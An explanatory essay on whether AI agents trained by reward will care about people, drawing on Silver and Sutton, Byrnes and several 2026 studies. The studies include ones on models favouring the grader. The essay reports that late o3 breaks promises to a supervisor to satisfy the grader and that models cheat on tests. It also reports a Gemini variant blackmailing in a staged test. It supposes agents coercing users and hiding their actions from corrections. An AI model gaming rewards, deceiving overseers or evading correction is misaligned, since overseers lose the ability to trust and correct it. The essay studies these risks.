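In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that human text is running out as a source of progress and that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

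They also warn that a system trained on people's writing inherits people's mistakes. If it had learned from the ideas of 5,000 years ago, it might attribute physical events to spirits. It can also inherit mistakes about what harms people. A model trained on eighteenth-century medical books would probably recommend bleeding for a fever. Reading more such books would not correct it, but finding out what happened to the patients might.

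Human raters usually score a model's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded rewards", which come from the results of following the advice. A person can report how a cake tasted or whether a headache got better, and an agent can learn from the report even if no expert would have predicted it. This could correct a weakness of human feedback. Raters who don't know that two medicines are dangerous together will approve the combination, but an agent could still learn of the danger from patients who get ill after taking it.

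An agent that pursued a single number, such as profit, would serve most users badly, so Silver and Sutton suggest adapting the reward to each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

reward = *a* × (drop in resting heart rate) + *b* × (hours of sleep) + *c* × (steps taken)

A neural network would set the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to suit the goal, and the user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction would gradually correct them. The agent would learn on its own how to raise the total.

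Silver and Sutton think such feedback could often correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage, and that an agent could notice when its behaviour distressed people and adjust. They admit that nothing guarantees this. Agents that work alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop thinking in human ways may be harder to interpret.

### Why such an agent might not care about people

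Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's reward system produces human motives, agrees that future agents will learn mainly from experience, but he expects them to be indifferent to people by default.

His argument starts from the observation that understanding someone does not create a wish to help them. If you see a man queue for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get ice cream, but you won't join the queue unless you already like it. Hunters use their understanding of how animals think to kill them, and callous people can pass the Sally-Anne test. An agent that learns what hurts people could use that knowledge to protect them or to harm them.

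Most people care about others, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that evolution built into the brain's reward system, alongside hunger and pain. In his account, one of these drives makes it pleasant to feel liked or admired, and together they lead people to follow norms and care how others feel even when they get no other benefit. Nobody knows in detail how the drives work, though Byrnes is trying to find out.

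Language models have no such drives, but Byrnes thinks they get something similar by imitation. If the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to produce "a". This turns observation directly into behaviour, so a model that reads how decent people talk can talk like them. The persona selection model also traces an assistant's character to people in the training text. By contrast, seeing somebody wave does not directly make a child wave. She waves back only if she wants to, and she is more likely to copy people she admires.

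An agent that learned nearly everything from grounded rewards would have neither social drives nor a tendency to imitate people. It would treat people well whenever that raised its reward, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect it to do so otherwise.

He also does not think user feedback would solve the problem. A capable agent rewarded for a user's fitness might get the most reward by forcing her to exercise, and one rewarded for her satisfaction might pressure her into saying she was satisfied. If every available combination of signals leads to similar behavior, adjusting their weights only replaces one danger with another. Developers could correct early failures, but a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and hide what it was doing.

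This argument is most convincing when the reward consists of simple measurements. In the later essay *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that such failures will return in future systems because developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. But developers can already have a language model score an agent against principles written in English, which brings values learned from text into the reward. The agent might still learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

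### Whether concern for others needs innate drives

In the online discussion of Byrnes's argument, one reader objected that people often care about results they will never experience. A captured revolutionary may choose to die under torture rather than give away a secret. Someone about to take a pill that will erase their memory of the act can still prefer to make a rabbit disappear painlessly rather than painfully. The reader concluded that a learner's own rewards can't produce this kind of concern, and that people must get it from evolution or by copying their culture.

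If that is right, imitation is an ordinary way for people to come to care, and a model that picks up kindness from text is less unusual than Byrnes suggests. Byrnes replied that keeping the secret does reward the revolutionary, because people want to feel admired, and that people copy their culture because they want to. On his account, human imitation depends on the social drives and could not replace them.

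Research on children fits both views. The signals Dahl recorded from mothers may teach toddlers to care about harm, but those signals may work only because a child already minds when her mother is angry.

Another reader worried that even if engineers succeeded in building human social instincts into a powerful AI, its mistakes might become permanent if it controlled the future. Human generations have so far been able to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Byrnes agrees that this is a danger and defends the approach only as possibly the least bad option.

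### Understanding values and adopting them

An earlier dispute also concerned the gap between knowing what people value and caring about it. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as people can. Some earlier writers on AI risk had seemed to expect that it would be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use, and Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing such a specification. Critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them.

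There is evidence for both sides. GPT-4 and people give similar ratings of how good or bad words are, while Baines's model endorsed a charter that it usually violated. But a specification that works well for answering questions may still be too weak to train another model. Suppose a model judges 999 out of 1,000 answers correctly but approves a harmful one. A person who asks it for advice will rarely notice. If developers use it to score millions of attempts by another model, it will approve thousands of harmful ones, and training will reinforce those that score better than the harmless alternatives.

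According to a hypothesis that draws on neuroscience and machine learning, human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn from conversation and culture and that are only loosely connected to innate drives. This would explain why people change their values after reading a book, hold values that contradict each other and fail to act on the ones they profess. It would also mean that curated text contains the main component of human values. The hypothesis is speculative, and even if true, something still has to connect the concept of kindness to kind behaviour. People make that connection through reward, habit and imitation, but not very reliably.

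Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, are more sceptical about text. They call a system weakly aligned if it behaves acceptably without understanding the values involved. For example, a program can protect privacy without understanding it by refusing to disclose anything on a list of personal data. Strong alignment requires a system to understand human values, reason about people's intentions and predict the effects of actions. Such a system could recognise a threat to somebody's dignity that nobody had listed in advance.

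In tests from 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all gave good answers to three questions that mentioned dignity, including one about a policeman who orders an Indian man off a pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. In four other scenarios where the question did not name the value at risk, ChatGPT recognised the problem in none and Copilot in one, while Gemini had mixed results on two and failed the others. Newer models have replaced all three, but later results show a similar pattern, including those about Mary and the mouldy crisps.

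Khamassi and his co-authors also claim that current techniques cannot teach a system a value as complex as dignity from descriptions of examples. Four scenarios are little evidence for that, and they themselves say that people usually learn about dignity through conversations about stories, myths and personal experiences. Strong alignment alone would not make a system safe either, because, as they acknowledge, a system could meet all three requirements and still intend harm. They also cite a warning from the philosopher Kathinka Evers that people are very good at interpreting dignity as something only one ethnic group has.

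### When reward builds on text

Human-like concepts can help a system learn values from reward. In a 2024 NeurIPS conference paper, Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths had simple agents choose repeatedly among actions described in words, with rewards that reflected people's value judgments. The agents estimated the value of an untried action from its similarity to actions they had already tried. Agents whose measure of similarity was closer to people's generalised better and made fewer bad choices while learning.

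For example, suppose an agent loses reward for reading a colleague's diary. If it groups actions as people do, it will probably avoid reading her messages too. An agent that groups them by wording may avoid reading library books instead. The experiments are good evidence that concepts learned from text can help a system that learns from reward. But they were designed so that the reward matched people's judgments, which can't be guaranteed in real training.

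Reward can also improve on habits that a model picked up from text. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. Before reinforcement learning, the models split their choices between the two much as their training text did. Although the key earned most of the rewards, further training taught the models to switch only when the hammer was the better choice. When the text showed the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions, reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible strategy.

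When the switch was rare in the text, however, reinforcement learning strengthened the old habit and made the models worse. An assistant might similarly fail to learn from experience that it should phone a dialysis patient about a change, because it will rarely try this if hardly any text shows an assistant doing so.

A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the starting point and the reward combine. Let π be the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, such as admitting a failure, and let *L* be the log-odds of that behaviour, log(π / (1 − π)). Then

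d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη · *g* · π(1 − π)

where *g* measures how much better attempts with the behaviour score than attempts without it, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Text and example conversations mostly determine the initial π, while the grader, the person or program that scores the attempts, determines *g*.

This kind of training works by comparing attempts that differ, so the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts rise about 25 times faster than those of an equally rewarding behaviour that appears in 1% of them. If *g* is negative, even a common behaviour declines. The researchers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that a behaviour's frequency can change dramatically. Their predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for *g*. A simple simulation in Geodesic's *toy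 models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows a related "rich-get-richer" effect.

Developers can't always set the starting point the way they want. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits, including blackmail in a staged test, that a version of Google's Gemini had after training on example conversations. They found that removing certain small sets of prompts did not get rid of the blackmail, but keeping those prompts and having a different model write the replies did. The trait apparently came largely from the model that wrote the original replies, but Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the examples passed it on.

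A value can even spread or disappear during reinforcement learning without affecting the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with an artificial learner that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

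Learning from reward could strengthen or weaken an assistant's concern for patients. If checking who might get hurt also helps it make fewer scheduling errors, training will strengthen the checking. If the checks make it run out of time, training will weaken them, even though nobody meant to discourage care.

Developers can also reward good values directly. In 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios about traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model. Its behaviour improved in areas that the training had not covered, and it became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. They found much weaker effects in other models. The improvements support the idea that practice can deepen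 values, but a model that had only become better at predicting what graders like might also do well on such tests.

### Models that side with the grader

Reward-seeking means acting to get a high score from the grader, which is whatever assigns the training reward, whether or not that is what people want. As long as the grader rewards what people want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-meaning one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

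They used synthetic document training on two copies of the same model. One copy read thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts according to which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

grader gap = (rate of double quotes in the first copy) − (rate of double quotes in the second copy)

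A large positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the leadership when they disagree. The documents had to give the two conflicting preferences, because a model that reads only about the grader's preference might infer that everyone shares it. Asking the model directly would not work well. When one model had to choose between users and graders, it reasoned that it should choose the users because graders would reward that.

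To check the method, Højmark's team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the team's measurement correctly showed whom each model had been trained to please. The gap for one style of code also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The effect was much smaller in a second model trained to cheat, which seemed to have adopted cheating less thoroughly.

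The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions tended to side more with the grader. Their preferences among users, the leadership and an invented European law changed much less.

In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

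| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a test where the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies official reports. These results show that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about reward, and that those beliefs could come from text, since the model had never received a reward from the grader that the documents described.

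The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table. Much of the text in the documents was about honesty, which may have made both copies more honest, and in the early version both sets of documents did reduce promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to the kinds of tasks they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, but nobody has tested this explanation.

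Byrnes now seems to have been too optimistic in 2025, when he expected companies to correct o3's dishonesty soon. He reasoned that training can penalise lies as readily as wrong answers in mathematics. Højmark and colleagues cite reports that training versions of several leading models reasoned about graders. They also cite the independent evaluator METR, which detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

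Theorists are trying to predict when reward-seeking will spread. A habit such as adding extra error checks to code may increase reward in only some tasks, but working out what the grader rewards can increase it in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of this idea, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, and enough variety can make up for the tendency being very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real models.

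If the toy model's result about variety holds, developers can't expect to remove reward-seeking just by adding more kinds of tasks. They would need tasks where pleasing the grader and doing what people want earn different scores, which is difficult because the grader assigns the scores. Reward is also only one thing a model might come to pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

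### Scored tasks and a child's life

Reinforcement learning does not seem to erase what models have learned about values. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader favored honesty, so it could still be honest. Kutasov's models also kept the benefits of their document training through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen a value when acting on it earns more reward, and can make the value conditional on reward when it doesn't. In the second case, the model keeps the concept but its goal changes, as happened with Baines's charter.

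These findings may not apply to lived experience, because the models practised on scored tasks. Children also learn to please whoever is judging them, and a toddler may bite her brother only when their mother has left the room. But he screams whether or not anybody is watching, and if Byrnes is right about innate drives, his distress can bother her without any help from their mother. She will also see him again later, when he may bite back or refuse to play. In most of the models' training, nobody they had wronged cried or reappeared in the next task, and the score was the only consequence that affected what the models learned.

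Silver and Sutton's agents would be in a situation more like a child's, because they would deal with the same people for years and learn from what happened to them. A patient's pain could count against an agent even if every expert had approved its advice. But the pain would be one signal among many, and the agent would usually receive it after somebody had been hurt. A toddler can learn from biting because her bites do little lasting damage. For an assistant to learn from results that cancelling dialysis is dangerous, some patients would have to miss their dialysis, so a clinic would want it to have learned this from text first.
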